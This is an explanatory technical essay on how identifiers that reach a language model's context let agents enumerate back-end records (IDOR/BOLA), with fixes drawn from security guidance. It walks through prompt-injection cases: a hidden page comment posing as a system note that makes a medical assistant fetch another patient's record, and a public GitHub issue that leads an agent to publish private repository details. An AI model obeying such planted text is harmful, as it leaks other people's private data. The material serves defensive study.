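# How internal identifiers in a language model's context open back-end systems to enumeration

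## How an identifier travels from a model's context into a back-end call

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, and by itself has no connection to a company's records. Companies provide that connection by building an application around the model. The application takes a user's question, adds company data that may be relevant, sends both to the model, and carries out any look-ups specified in the model's output. Customer-service chatbots and assistants that answer questions about a firm's internal documents work this way.

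Those look-ups use identifiers. An identifier is a value that selects one record, file, user or customer organisation, such as an invoice number, a file path, an email address or a long random string. The application's back end consists of the databases and internal services that hold the records. For each request, it should check that the record exists and that the requester may see it, but some back ends check only that the record exists. Anyone who has or can guess a valid identifier can then get the record, and a person who tries many identifiers, or uses a known one to find others, can collect records in bulk. Security engineers call this enumeration.

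The missing check is an old fault in web software. A language model adds a new way to reach it, because the text the model reads often contains identifiers, and the model can copy, alter or extend them in its requests to the back end.

### What the model reads and how it requests a look-up

A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. It usually includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, passages the application retrieved from a document store, and the results of earlier look-ups. Retrieval software often attaches metadata to its passages, such as paths, author names and document numbers, so identifiers can enter the context without anyone asking for them.

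All of this reaches the model as one sequence. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the rest. But a number in that sequence has no reliable label for who supplied it or who may use it.

The developer declares a tool so that the model can request a look-up. A typical declaration appears in FailMed AI, a deliberately flawed medical assistant whose code was published by the security company Quarkslab. The declaration has a name (`get_patient_medical_history`), a one-sentence description of what the tool does, and an input schema that defines the tool's arguments. The schema lists one required argument, a text string for the patient's number. The application sends this declaration to the model with the system prompt and the conversation.

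The model can then answer in prose or produce a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each argument. The application, not the model, executes the call. It runs its own function with the values from the request, queries the database, and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write its reply.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, notes in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that agent systems call the model repeatedly and use earlier output to direct later steps. An identifier returned in one result can therefore become the argument of the next call without human involvement.

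### An invoice look-up

Suppose a wholesaler gives its customers an assistant with a single tool:

```
name:         get_invoice
description:  Returns one invoice, given its number.
arguments:    invoice_id   required, text, exactly five digits
```

Priya works for a customer called Harrow Foods and has logged in to pay invoice 48213. Invoice 48214 belongs to a different customer, but its number can end up in the back-end call in several ways.

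- Priya types it, by mistake or on purpose.
- She asks for "last month's invoice" and gives no number. The tool requires one, so the model fills in something plausible, perhaps a small change to a number it has already seen.
- The number appears elsewhere in the context, for instance in a PDF that Priya uploaded or in the result of an earlier call, and the model copies it.

The application receives the same request each time, `get_invoice` with the value 48214. If it validates the request against the schema, the request passes because 48214 has five digits. The schema would reject "48-214" or "latest", but it doesn't specify whose invoice 48214 is, and it is the same for every customer.

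A developer could generate a separate declaration for each user that lists the invoice numbers the user may request, so the schema would carry some information about access rights. But the developer would first have to work out which invoices each user may see, and the application would still have to enforce the list when the call arrives. The list would also put all of those numbers into the model's context.

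The same gap exists in the formats that programmers use to describe ordinary web services. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) traces part of the access problem to interface description languages such as the widely used OpenAPI, which have no notion of an object and so give developers no well-defined way to specify who may access one. Developers therefore design from a description that leaves out the objects the running system handles, and a tool schema inherits that weakness along with the general style.

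### The missing check: IDOR and object-level authorization

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's public catalogue of the types of mistake that make software insecure. Its entry *CWE-639* covers systems whose authorization does not stop one user from reaching another user's record by "modifying the key value identifying the data". This weakness is better known as insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* uses that name for applications that use a value from the user to fetch an object without sufficient authorization checks.

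Both texts use invoices as an example. In OWASP's, the invoice number is in the web address, and changing it brings up somebody else's invoice. MITRE's example is closer to the assistant's case. A page shows the logged-in user a list of their own invoices, the user picks one, and the code fetches it by number. The code passes the number to the database as a parameter, which prevents SQL injection (an attack in which input text changes the database command itself). But a user who bypasses the list and sends the number of someone else's invoice still gets that invoice. A tool call that has passed schema validation has the same weakness, because an identifier can be well formed and still belong to someone else.

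This code lacks object-level authorization, which checks on every request whether the requester may access the particular record. Panigrahi, in *OWASP API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA)*, gives OWASP's rule that every web interface endpoint that receives an object's ID and acts on the object should make this check. OWASP ranked the lack of this check first in its 2023 list of API flaws. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* calls it the most common and damaging flaw on the list, and explains that servers often keep too little track of the client's state and rely on the object IDs that the client sends.

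Requiring a login does not fix this flaw. MITRE expects the attacker to be an authenticated user in most cases, and the vulnerable route in Quarkslab's assistant requires a login. The application identified the user but never checked whether that user was allowed to access the record.

The terms overlap. IDOR, as OWASP uses it, is broader than CWE-639 because it also covers path traversal, where someone edits a file path to get outside the permitted folder. Broken object-level authorization (BOLA) may be broader still. In version 4.20 of the CWE catalogue (April 2026), MITRE noted that it suspects IDOR is part of BOLA and that more research is needed into how people use the two terms. The distinction matters little for language-model applications, because file paths and record numbers both appear as tool arguments and the remedy is the same.

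The definitions also assume that a user supplies or modifies a value, but Priya may have modified nothing. If the model invents 48214, the invoice goes to the wrong company even though there is no attacker. A back end should therefore treat every argument a model produces as if a hostile user had typed it, because a hostile user may have supplied it.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Besides supplying a number, text can make a model follow instructions its operator did not intend, which is called prompt injection. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the text need not be visible to a person, provided the model parses it. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that in the direct form, the attacker types the instruction into the application. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in material the model will read, such as a web page. *From Prompt Injection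 to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with first demonstrating the direct form and Greshake and colleagues with extending it to the indirect one.

Quarkslab tried three approaches on its medical assistant, logged in as John Doe, patient 1. When the system prompt only described the tool, the assistant returned another patient's history in response to a plain request by patient number. This hardly counts as injection, since the user simply asked for the record. The testers then added a sentence to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the current patient's records, and the same request failed. Finally, they sent the assistant a web page that looked like a diabetes study. Its source code contained a comment, invisible to an ordinary reader, written to look like a system note requesting patient 2's data. The assistant fetched the record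 and displayed it.

The demonstration used a deliberately vulnerable application and a small model from March 2024, and it reported no success rates. It shows that the route exists, but not how often a current model would take it. Susceptibility seems to vary a good deal between models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in five scenarios for a related flaw, in which an attacker induces a server to send web requests on the attacker's behalf, and found substantial differences, but they did not test IDOR.

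OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August, still ranks prompt injection first, although few such attacks are on record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

None of this requires prompt injection. OWASP lists hallucination, in which a model produces false content without being manipulated, alongside injection as a common trigger for damaging actions.

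### The confused deputy

When a back end with access rules still returns 48214, the reason is often that the rules apply to the application and not to Priya. The standard account of this problem is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who "came to know the name" of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system let it write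 to the file, and the billing data was lost.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse files outside the user's own directory, but users had good reason to name files elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would mean another change to the compiler. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong, though nobody had edited it, when someone gave the compiler the extra licence.

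He attributes the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of the user who started it, with no way to state which one a given request relied on. A deputy here is a program that acts for someone else, and a confused deputy uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it.

The modern counterpart of the compiler's licence is the service account, a login that belongs to the application and often has access to every user's records. OWASP describes a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects to the repository through a privileged account that can open everyone's files. In the invoice example, `get_invoice` would connect to the database as the assistant. The database would check the assistant's permission to read invoices, not Priya's, and return invoice 48214 to be shown to her.

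A system prompt that forbids certain requests resembles one of the repairs Hardy rejected, a compiler with a list of forbidden file names. The prompt has to anticipate every case, and it can block legitimate requests. For example, an outside accountant who works for both Harrow and its neighbour may be entitled to both invoices. A tool that was safe while it ran under each user's own login also becomes unsafe when someone moves it to a service account, even if its code stays the same.

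The assistant may lack a remedy that was available for the compiler. Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler open a file explicitly under the user's authority and fail if the user could not have opened it. An assistant on a service account may have no user authority to switch to. Priya logs in with her own rights, but no downstream system receives them unless the developer passes her identity along with the call.

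Writers disagree somewhat about which component is the confused deputy. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the term to the model in some tool-using settings, though they hold that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to the underlying flaw rather than creating it. Quarkslab applies the term to the tool, which fits Hardy's definition better because the credentials belong to the tool and the model has no authority of its own to misuse. The distinction matters for repair because replacing the model with a better-behaved one leaves the tool's excessive authority in place.

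Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. According to GNU's *confused deputy*, the underlying problem can arise when designation and authorization are separate. An invoice number designates an invoice but doesn't authorize access to it, which is harmless only if something else does the authorizing. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the capability idea to present-day agents and predicts that these agents will increase the number of confusable deputies.

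### Four steps, and who can break each

A leak of the kind that Priya's example illustrates needs four things to happen in order.

1. The identifier enters the context. The people who write the retrieval code and the tools can remove identifiers from the text the model reads. They can't prevent a user from typing one, and removal does nothing about a number that the model makes up.
2. The model puts the identifier in a call. The model's developer can make this less likely through training, and the operator through the system prompt. The tool's designer has a stronger option, which is to declare a tool that takes no identifier. One of Quarkslab's two repairs does this: the function reads the patient's number from the login session, so the model has no value to fill in.
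3. The back end accepts the call. The programmer of the function, or the owner of the database, can refuse any record that the requester has no right to.
4. The result reaches someone not entitled to it. The application's developer can filter replies before displaying them. By then the record is already in the context, and a model can summarise or translate it into a form that a filter for exact strings would miss.

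Quarkslab documented the whole sequence in its demonstration, publishing the schema, the unguarded query and the resulting output. The testers sent the malicious page and saw the stolen record themselves. If a stranger had planted the page in an indirect attack, the record would have appeared on John Doe's screen, exposing another patient's history to him, but the stranger would have needed another channel to obtain it.

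The back end is where the requester's identity, the record and the record's owner can all be compared, when it decides whether to accept a call. A retrieval filter runs before anyone knows which record a call will request, and a model has only text to rely on, some of which may be false. OWASP therefore recommends that downstream systems handle authorization and check every request against policy, and it advises against relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. It classes logging and rate limits as ways to contain the damage. They slow enumeration but don't prevent the first record from being wrongly returned.

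### Disclosure of the identifier alone

Priya's assistant can also leak an identifier without fetching any invoice. Suppose she asks about a late delivery, and the reply mentions that the same delay affected invoice 48214. This is indirect disclosure, because the application has revealed a value that points to a record. Direct disclosure would have shown her the invoice's contents, such as a price or company name.

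She learns from the value that the record exists. That matters little for an invoice, but the mere existence of a patient number in a specialist clinic's files, or of a folder for an unannounced merger, can be sensitive. A descriptive file path reveals some content too, through its wording. She also learns how the company names its records. A five-digit number one higher than her own suggests a counter, which may prompt her to try nearby numbers.

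Most importantly, the value works as a selector in a later call, even if it is a random identifier. Such identifiers are hard to guess, but Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk* observes that this protection ends once an attacker finds the identifier for an account, and locates the real fault in the authorization mechanism. An attacker can read even a long random string if the application puts it into the context and the model repeats it. OWASP's testing guide advises testers to set up at least two accounts, so that they already hold valid references to another user's objects and needn't spend time guessing. An assistant that mentions other people's record numbers saves an attacker the same guessing.

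Tool declarations, which reveal what functions exist and what kind of value each one takes, can leak in the same indirect way. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranks hidden context exposure eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Meiri (2026), writing for the network-security vendor Akamai in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports that attackers increasingly map tool schemas and system logic before attempting an exploit.

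How much an exposed identifier matters depends on the back end. OWASP's *4.4 Authorisation of direct object references* treats a reference to an internal object as open to manipulation unless an access control check is in place, and gives the example of a bank that uses account numbers as its database keys. Quarkslab's other repair adds such a check by keeping the patient-number argument and comparing it with the logged-in user. When the function refuses a request, its error message still includes the user's own patient number, a small whole number that hints at the numbering scheme. An attacker can't use that hint in the repaired function, which rejects every number except the user's own, but a second function over the same database without the comparison would accept the next number up.

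## Document assistants that show the model paths, authors and document numbers

An assistant that answers questions about a company's documents may show its model the file's path, author and document number above every passage it fetches, whatever the user asked. Developers include these fields because they help the search find relevant passages and let the assistant cite its sources. Document systems use the same values to look files up, so the model can pass them to any tool it has that opens, lists or searches files.

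### How a field gets from a file to the model

Programmers often build the retrieval software behind a document assistant with an open-source framework such as LlamaIndex or LangChain. The metadata takes roughly the same route in both.

1. A loader reads a file from a folder, a website or a service such as Google Drive. It produces the file's text and a dictionary of metadata, which is a set of named fields with values.
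2. A splitter cuts the text into passages, because whole documents are often too long for the model. LangChain splits 14 pages of its own documentation into 782 passages in its tutorial, with a target of 1,000 characters per passage and an overlap of 200.
3. Each passage inherits the file's metadata. According to LlamaIndex's *Defining and Customizing Documents*, every field set on a document appears on every passage made from it.
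4. The application converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with the text and the metadata.
5. When a user asks a question, the search engine finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
6. A template turns each of those passages into text for the model. LlamaIndex's default template prints each metadata field on its own line as a name, a colon and a value, then a blank line, then the passage.

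The path, author and document number describe the whole file, so the model sees the same values above a harmless paragraph about parking as above the most sensitive paragraph in the document.

### What the two frameworks show by default

By default, LlamaIndex shows the model all metadata. A developer can hide a field by adding its name to the `excluded_llm_metadata_keys` list, and a second list controls which fields are left out of the embedding. Any new field therefore reaches the model until someone adds it to the first list.

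Some loaders fill in these lists automatically. LlamaIndex's *SimpleDirectoryReader* describes how the basic file loader attaches the full path, file name, type, size and three dates. The source code in LlamaIndex's *Simple directory reader* then hides everything except the path, which a comment says is kept because it is very important context for the passage. The dates stay in storage so that later steps can favour recent documents. Hiding the file name does little for confidentiality, because the path ends with it.

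The Google Drive loader in LlamaIndex's *Google* shows the model more. It attaches each file's ID, author, path, type, creation date and last-modified date, then passes the files to the basic file loader, which applies the exclusion list described above. That list contains names such as `file_type` and `creation_date`, but the Drive loader calls its fields "mime type" and "created at". None of the names match, so, judging from the code of both loaders, the model sees all six fields by default.

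The "author" is the display name of the file's owner, or "Shared Drive" for files on a shared drive. The loader can also run under a service account, which lets it index any files people have shared with that account. These may include files that a particular user of the assistant cannot open.

Other Google loaders in the same package attach values that work directly as selectors. The Google Docs loader fetches documents by ID and includes that ID in the metadata. The Google Chat loader attaches the IDs of the chat space and the sender, along with the text of any quoted message. The calendar loader attaches no metadata but writes the organiser's name and email address into the text of each event, so a metadata exclusion list can't remove them.

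How much metadata a LangChain assistant shows the model by default depends on which example the developer copies. A May 2026 version of LangChain's tutorial builds an agent whose search tool prints a passage's entire metadata dictionary above its text. This does no harm in the tutorial, where the only document is a public blog post and the only field is its web address. A developer who reused the code with a company's files would print whatever metadata the loader attached. *docs*, an update to LangChain's documentation by Tripathi and Bagatur, lists a file's full path and owner among the extended metadata that LangChain's Google Drive loader can supply. The JavaScript edition of the tutorial prints only the source field.

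The same tutorial has a second pattern, a two-step chain that always searches first and then calls the model once. It shows the model only the text of the passages. LangChain's ready-made function for this, *create_stuff_documents_chain*, accepts an optional template for each document. In an older copy of the reference hosted by DataStax, the default template contains only the page content, and a developer who wants another field has to name it. This is safer because a new field stays hidden from the model until a developer adds it to the template.

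In a more recent version of the tutorial, the search tool writes each passage to a file in the agent's working storage and returns a path, such as `/retrieved/a1b2c3d4/chunk_1.md`, and a second agent opens the file. LangChain still puts a source header at the top of each passage. The returned path leads only to a passage the search has already found, so it is much less useful to an attacker than a path in the company's file store. But the second agent has general tools for reading and searching files, so developers need to keep one user's working storage out of reach of another user's session.

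These defaults change between versions, and a developer can replace any of them. Printing the final text sent to the model is the reliable way to find out what a particular assistant shows it, and LlamaIndex has a function for this. A log of the search results is unreliable because it may include fields that the template later drops.

### A constructed example

The following company, people and files are invented. Tom works in facilities at Wyke Engineering and asks the firm's assistant where visitors to the Leeds site should park. The search returns one passage, which Tom may read:

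```
file path: Projects/Kestrel/Visits/parking.docx
author: Marta Olsen
document number: 20417

Visitors to the Leeds site should book a parking space
two working days ahead.
```

The assistant has three tools:

```
open_document     number   returns the text of one document
list_folder       path     returns the names and numbers of a folder's contents
search_by_owner   name     returns the paths and numbers of a person's documents
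```

All three connect to the document store through a service account. The back end checks that the document, folder or person exists, and nothing else. Among the files in the store are these six:

| Number | Path | Owner | May Tom read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20415 | HR/Reviews/ashworth.docx | Dan Reyes | No |
| 20416 | Projects/Kestrel/Bids/prices.xlsx | Marta Olsen | No |
| 20417 | Projects/Kestrel/Visits/parking.docx | Marta Olsen | Yes |
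| 20418 | Legal/Disputes/settlement.docx | Ines Okafor | No |
| 20533 | Projects/Kestrel/Visits/attendees.docx | Dan Reyes | No |
| 20761 | HR/Reviews/summary.docx | Marta Olsen | No |

`open_document` accepts the document number. Calling it with 20417 returns the parking note, 20416 returns the price sheet, and 20418 returns the draft settlement. These files are unrelated, except that they were saved at about the same time. Anyone who keeps counting can collect files from every department, one call at a time.

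`list_folder` accepts the path. Listing the Visits folder shows the attendee list and its number, 20533, which `open_document` accepts. Dropping the last part of the path gives `Projects/Kestrel`. Listing that folder shows another called Bids, and listing Bids gives the number of the price sheet. This takes almost no guessing, because each result supplies the exact value for the next call. It also lets a person look for a particular subject, which counting through document numbers does not.

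The author's name printed above the parking note works with `search_by_owner`, which returns the price sheet, the parking note and the summary of staff reviews. The result also shows that the summary is in `HR/Reviews`. Listing that folder reveals Ashworth's performance review, which Marta does not own, and a third call can request the file.

| Field in the passage | First call it makes possible | Forbidden documents it leads to |
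|---|---|---|
| Document number | `open_document` with a nearby number | Any of the five, by counting |
| Path | `list_folder` with this folder or the one above | 20416, 20533 |
| Author | `search_by_owner` with the name | 20416, 20761, then 20415 through the HR folder |

Removing one field doesn't help much. If the developer hides the document number, someone can still reach the price sheet, because the folder listing and the owner search both return its number, 20416. If `list_folder` accepts the top of the store as a path, they can also reach every document by path.

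Unlike the other routes, the author route works only if the search tool accepts a name in the form the model has seen. If the tool requires an account ID or email address, the model would need to find that value elsewhere or guess it from the name, which is often easy for email addresses.

Tom might ask in good faith, "Who else is coming on the Leeds visit?", and the model might reasonably list the folder, open the attendee list and answer him. No one has injected anything, and Tom may not realise he wasn't entitled to the answer. A hidden instruction in a document could start the same calls, as in Quarkslab's medical assistant.

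A back end that checked Tom's rights would return the parking note and refuse the other five, whichever tool the model called.

### A back end that accepted an owner search

The example assumes a back end that accepts an owner's name without checking who is asking. Erez Metula describes a real back end like this in *When the AI Builds Your API Call*, which he posted on LinkedIn on 21 October 2025 and AppSec Labs, a security-testing company, republished in 2026.

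The system was a document manager with an internal AI engine. Users asked questions about documents, a model answered them, and the engine translated free text into calls to the internal services. An attacker entered a prompt that made the system assemble a document search instead of answering a question. The search settings named an administrator as the owner of the documents and included sensitive documents. The back end ran the search without any filter and returned documents that the attacker should never have been able to see.

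The owner value came from the attacker's prompt, not from metadata, so hiding author names from the model would not have prevented this attack.

If the back end had a rule about sensitive documents, the second setting let the model turn it off by filling in a field. Metula calls the case a new version of IDOR. An invoice number selects one document, but an owner's name selects a whole set, so a single accepted call can expose a lot more.

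Metula reports all four steps of the leak but does not name the system, say how many documents came back or include any logs. Metula gives the request as an example of the kind of prompt used, so the actual wording may have been different, and does not say whether the attacker was one of the company's testers. A service account with access to everyone's files would explain why the search worked, but Metula does not say which login the engine used.

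The same post mentions other systems in which a model produced a web address and the server fetched it as part of the answer. In Metula's example, the address belongs to an internal service that returns a customer's balance, and it contains the customer's number. The link-fetching feature can look up the balance without a declared tool for it, so a developer who reviews only the declared tools would miss this way for an identifier to reach a back-end system.

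An attacker can guess that a system has an administrator, but to pull a particular employee's files they need the name as the system records it, which the author field supplies. This last connection is an inference. The frameworks' code shows that identifiers from metadata reach the model, and AppSec Labs shows that a back end in a different system ran a search with an owner value it should have checked. The AppSec Labs case does not document a leak that begins with a file's metadata.

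### Why filtering the passages is not enough

Many designs for document assistants filter passages by permission before the model reads them. *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (Chen and Taipalus, 2026) describes a system built this way for medical questions, with 16,412 question-answer pairs in 16 categories such as symptoms, treatment and prevention. A separate database records which categories each role may read. Patients may read four, which hold about 30% of the pairs.

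A model works out which categories a user's question concerns. The program then drops any category that the user's role may not read, and the search returns only passages from the rest. Because the permissions come from the database, a mistake by the model or a manipulated prompt may make the results less relevant but should not give the user access to a forbidden category.

A filter like this decides whether to let each passage through. In Tom's case it would correctly let through the passage from the parking note, because Tom may read that note. But the passage's header names a folder that also contains a forbidden file, and its number is next to two others. Its text could also refer to a forbidden file directly, for instance with "For prices, see document 20416." Minutes, emails and reports often refer to other documents. A developer can strip the header, but removing every reference from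 the text would damage the documents.

The filter has also run before the model calls `open_document`. If that tool doesn't apply the same rule, the assistant can reach the same document store in two ways, and only one checks permissions. Chen and Taipalus's design avoids the problem because the model receives the passages and writes an answer without any further tools. LangChain's two-step chain also gives the model no tools. In either system, an identifier could still appear in a reply, which is the indirect disclosure described earlier, but the model couldn't send it to a back end. Adding a tool that opens files by number would let the model do that, even if the filter stayed the same.

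The search tool can have the same fault. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests*, a practitioner's essay, describes a search function that takes only a text query and runs it on an index of every customer's documents. The application is supposed to add the customer's identity as a filter, and a search without that filter returns other customers' passages. The essay also warns that a cache of earlier results can give one customer another's data if it doesn't separate results by customer, even when the service behind it would have refused the request. The essay claims that this is the most common privacy bug in agent systems, but the claim rests on the writer's experience, and the essay gives no figures for how often the bug occurs in document assistants.

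The essay proposes a useful test. The tester, acting as one customer, stores a long random string in a document, a memory entry or a tool argument, then uses the assistant as another customer and searches the replies, caches and logs for the string. To check metadata as well, the tester could put one such string in a folder name and another in an author field.

### Citations and access filters

Citations and permission filters both depend on document metadata, which is a good reason to store it. It is a much weaker reason to show the metadata to the model, because software can use those fields without the model reading them.

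Permission filtering happens in the search engine. Chen and Taipalus's system stores the category beside the embedding in its database, and the search compares it with the user's permitted categories. The filter works even if the model that writes the answer isn't given the category.

The search can also use metadata to rank passages. If the embedding includes the path, a question about Kestrel can match the parking note even though the note never mentions the project. The two exclusion lists let a developer include a field in the embedding but hide it from the model, and LlamaIndex gives the file name as an example of such a field.

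The application can keep the metadata and add the citations itself. LangChain's search tool returns text for the model and, for the application, an "artifact" containing the original passages with their metadata. The application can take the path from the artifact and show it as a link under the reply. The tutorial's tool also includes the whole metadata dictionary in the model's text, but the links don't require this.

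This works well for a list of sources at the end of a reply. If each sentence needs its own citation, the model needs a label to indicate which passage it used. The label can be a short one that the server translates into the real path or number.

Hiding a field can still make answers worse. If Tom asks who wrote the parking note, the model needs the author's name. A folder name like "Superseded" shows that a policy is out of date. Chen and Taipalus cite a medical study's publication date as metadata that helps a model answer precisely, and LlamaIndex's developers evidently thought the path was worth keeping. None of them measures how much accuracy an assistant loses when the model can't see a path or an author.

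It makes sense to decide field by field what to show the model, based on whether the model needs the value to answer and whether any tool accepts it. In Tom's assistant, a date would be safe to print because no tool takes one. The document number is the easiest to hide, since it contains no information about parking and selects a file directly. The path and the author are harder because they can help with an answer, but tools also accept them as arguments.

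Tom may be able to see Marta's name anyway by opening the parking note himself. Hiding the name from the model makes the model less likely to put it into a search unasked or because of instructions in a malicious document. Tom can still type the name into a prompt, just as the attacker in Metula's case supplied the owner.

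## GitHub's MCP server: from a repository's author to private repositories

In Metula's case, the back end ran an owner search for someone with no right to the results. On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a demonstration in which an agent also went from a person to that person's files. Here the person was the user who had started the agent and was entitled to read the files. The leak happened because the agent then published what it had read.

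### MCP, GitHub and the access token

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which its owner can make public or private. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue, which is a bug report or request. Anyone can also read the repository's pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code with descriptions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that declares tools. An application such as Claude Desktop passes the declarations to its model and sends the model's tool calls to the server. GitHub publishes an MCP server for its site that lets a model read files and issues and create pull requests.

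The server needs a credential for this. Users who run it on their own machine create a personal access token, a string that stands in for their login, and choose its permissions. In mid-2025, GitHub told them to enable whatever permissions they felt comfortable granting their AI tools. GitHub also hosts a remote version that accepts either a token or OAuth, in which the user approves an application's access on a consent screen.

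A token's scope is what it permits, such as reading files or opening pull requests. GitHub's "fine-grained" tokens also let the user choose which repositories the token can access. The model doesn't need to see the token, because the server attaches it to each request. In version 0.5.0, released shortly after the demonstration, GitHub turned on every group of tools by default, so the token's scope was the main limit on what an agent could do.

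### The demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, describes a test account, ukend0464. It had a public repository, `pacman`, with a simple version of the game, and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, and, acting as the attacker, opened an issue on `pacman`.

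The issue praised the project and said it was a pity that its author was not better known. It proposed reading the README file (the introductory page) of each of the author's repositories, then adding a chapter about the author and a list of the author's other repositories to the `pacman` README. It also claimed that the author did not care about privacy. All of this was in plain, visible text.

The researchers then played the user and, according to a copy of the Invariant Labs post, typed "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!" The agent read the issues, fetched data from private repositories and opened a pull request on `pacman`. The pull request contained the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The new text never entered the README itself, as heise online's *Attack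 via GitHub MCP server* points out, but anyone could read the pull request.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has chosen "Always Allow" or approves calls without reading them. Invariant Labs believes that many users choose "Always Allow", and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that people who use agents heavily grow tired of checking every request.

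The post documents one session on a demonstration account, using a model from May 2025. It gives no success rate and reports no real victim, but it shows that a visible, rather clumsy request from a stranger was enough in that session.

### What the author's name did

The published account only partly supports the conclusion that the agent took the author's name from the public repository and used it to look up the private ones. The issue referred to "the author" and "the user" without giving an account name, and Invariant Labs does not specify which call listed the repositories or what value the agent passed to it. Its post links to a full trace of the session for those details.

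The agent could have found the account name in at least two places. It is the first half of the repository's address, `ukend0464/pacman`, and GitHub's server has a tool, `get_me`, that returns the profile of the account the token belongs to. The user's request mentioned "my" repository without giving an account name, so the agent may have needed `get_me` just to find `pacman`. The agent could then have used the name in a repository search, though this is an inference.

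The author's name was not secret. The attacker could see it in the repository's address, and could have searched GitHub for the same owner and found only the public repositories. The agent's search would also have returned private ones because it ran with the user's token, which controls how many of the owner's repositories a search returns. Hiding the author's name from the model would have given no protection here, though the same measure gave Tom's document assistant a little.

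In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the open-source developer Simon Willison considers the request for "all other repos the user is working on" to be the key part of the attack. The attacker did not have to know any private repository's name, or even that one existed.

### Listing calls

A listing call is a function that returns identifiers. It may take a broad selector, such as an owner's name or a folder, or none. In the Wyke Engineering example, `list_folder` and `search_by_owner` were listing calls, and their results supplied the exact values for the next call.

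Guessing identifiers is much slower than listing them. Someone who counts through five-digit invoice numbers may need up to 100,000 calls, most of which may fail, and counting doesn't work on names like Jupiter Star. If a listing call returns 12 repositories, the agent can read all 12 READMEs with 12 more calls, all of which can succeed. Monitoring for bursts of failed look-ups would therefore detect nothing unusual.

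Removing these functions isn't a realistic fix, since a user who asks which of their projects have open bugs needs one. But a name alone can be sensitive, such as the name of a folder for an unannounced merger. Willison notes that the pull request exposed the names of the private repositories.

According to the documentation for its data labels on pkg.go.dev, GitHub now labels the whole result of a repository search as private if any repository in it is private. It also labels the output of `get_me` as private, because the profile includes how many private repositories the user has.

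### Four permitted actions

The table reconstructs the session's four kinds of action from the published account. The second is partly inferred, since the names of the private repositories had to come from somewhere.

| Action | May the token's owner do this? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues on `pacman` | Yes, as may anyone | The stranger's request enters the context |
| Find the user's other repositories | Yes | Private repository names enter the context |
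| Read files in private repositories | Yes | Personal details enter the context |
| Open a pull request on `pacman` | Yes | The names and details become public |

The first two steps of the leak, in which identifiers enter the context and the model puts them into calls, can be inferred from what the agent published, though the post's text does not include the exact arguments. In the third step, GitHub's back end correctly accepted the calls. No object-level check was missing, so this is not a case of IDOR. The failure came in the fourth step. The attacker needed no extra channel to collect the result, whereas a stranger who planted a page for Quarkslab's medical assistant would need one.

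*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) correctly attributes the attack partly to the token, which gives blanket access within the authorised repositories with no confirmation for each file. But a prompt before each file would only check whether the user may read it, which the token already establishes. A more useful check would be whether text from the file may go into a public pull request after a stranger's issue has entered the context, and no single row of the table contains enough information to decide that.

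Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta." Removing any of the three would have prevented this leak. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, proposed limiting an agent to two of the three in any one session.

Others in the thread doubted that this was an attack. One argued that a user who gives an agent a token for private repositories should expect the agent to access them. Another replied that the person who granted the access was not the attacker. The reply is more convincing, because GitHub would not have given the stranger this data directly.

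Another suggestion in the thread was to treat the agent as a confused deputy and limit it to its user's rights, but it already had exactly those rights. Hardy's compiler drew on two sources of authority, whereas this agent had one and took instructions from two people. Checking the user's rights doesn't show which of the two is behind a given call.

Commenters also disagreed about whether GitHub's server should have stopped the sequence. One said the server should never allow a session to mix public and private repositories. Another asked how a server could detect that separate calls were related. A server could record each session, but the record wouldn't include what the model had read through other servers. The application that runs the model receives every result, so it is a better place for the check. Invariant Labs likewise says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub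 cannot solve the problem alone by patching it.

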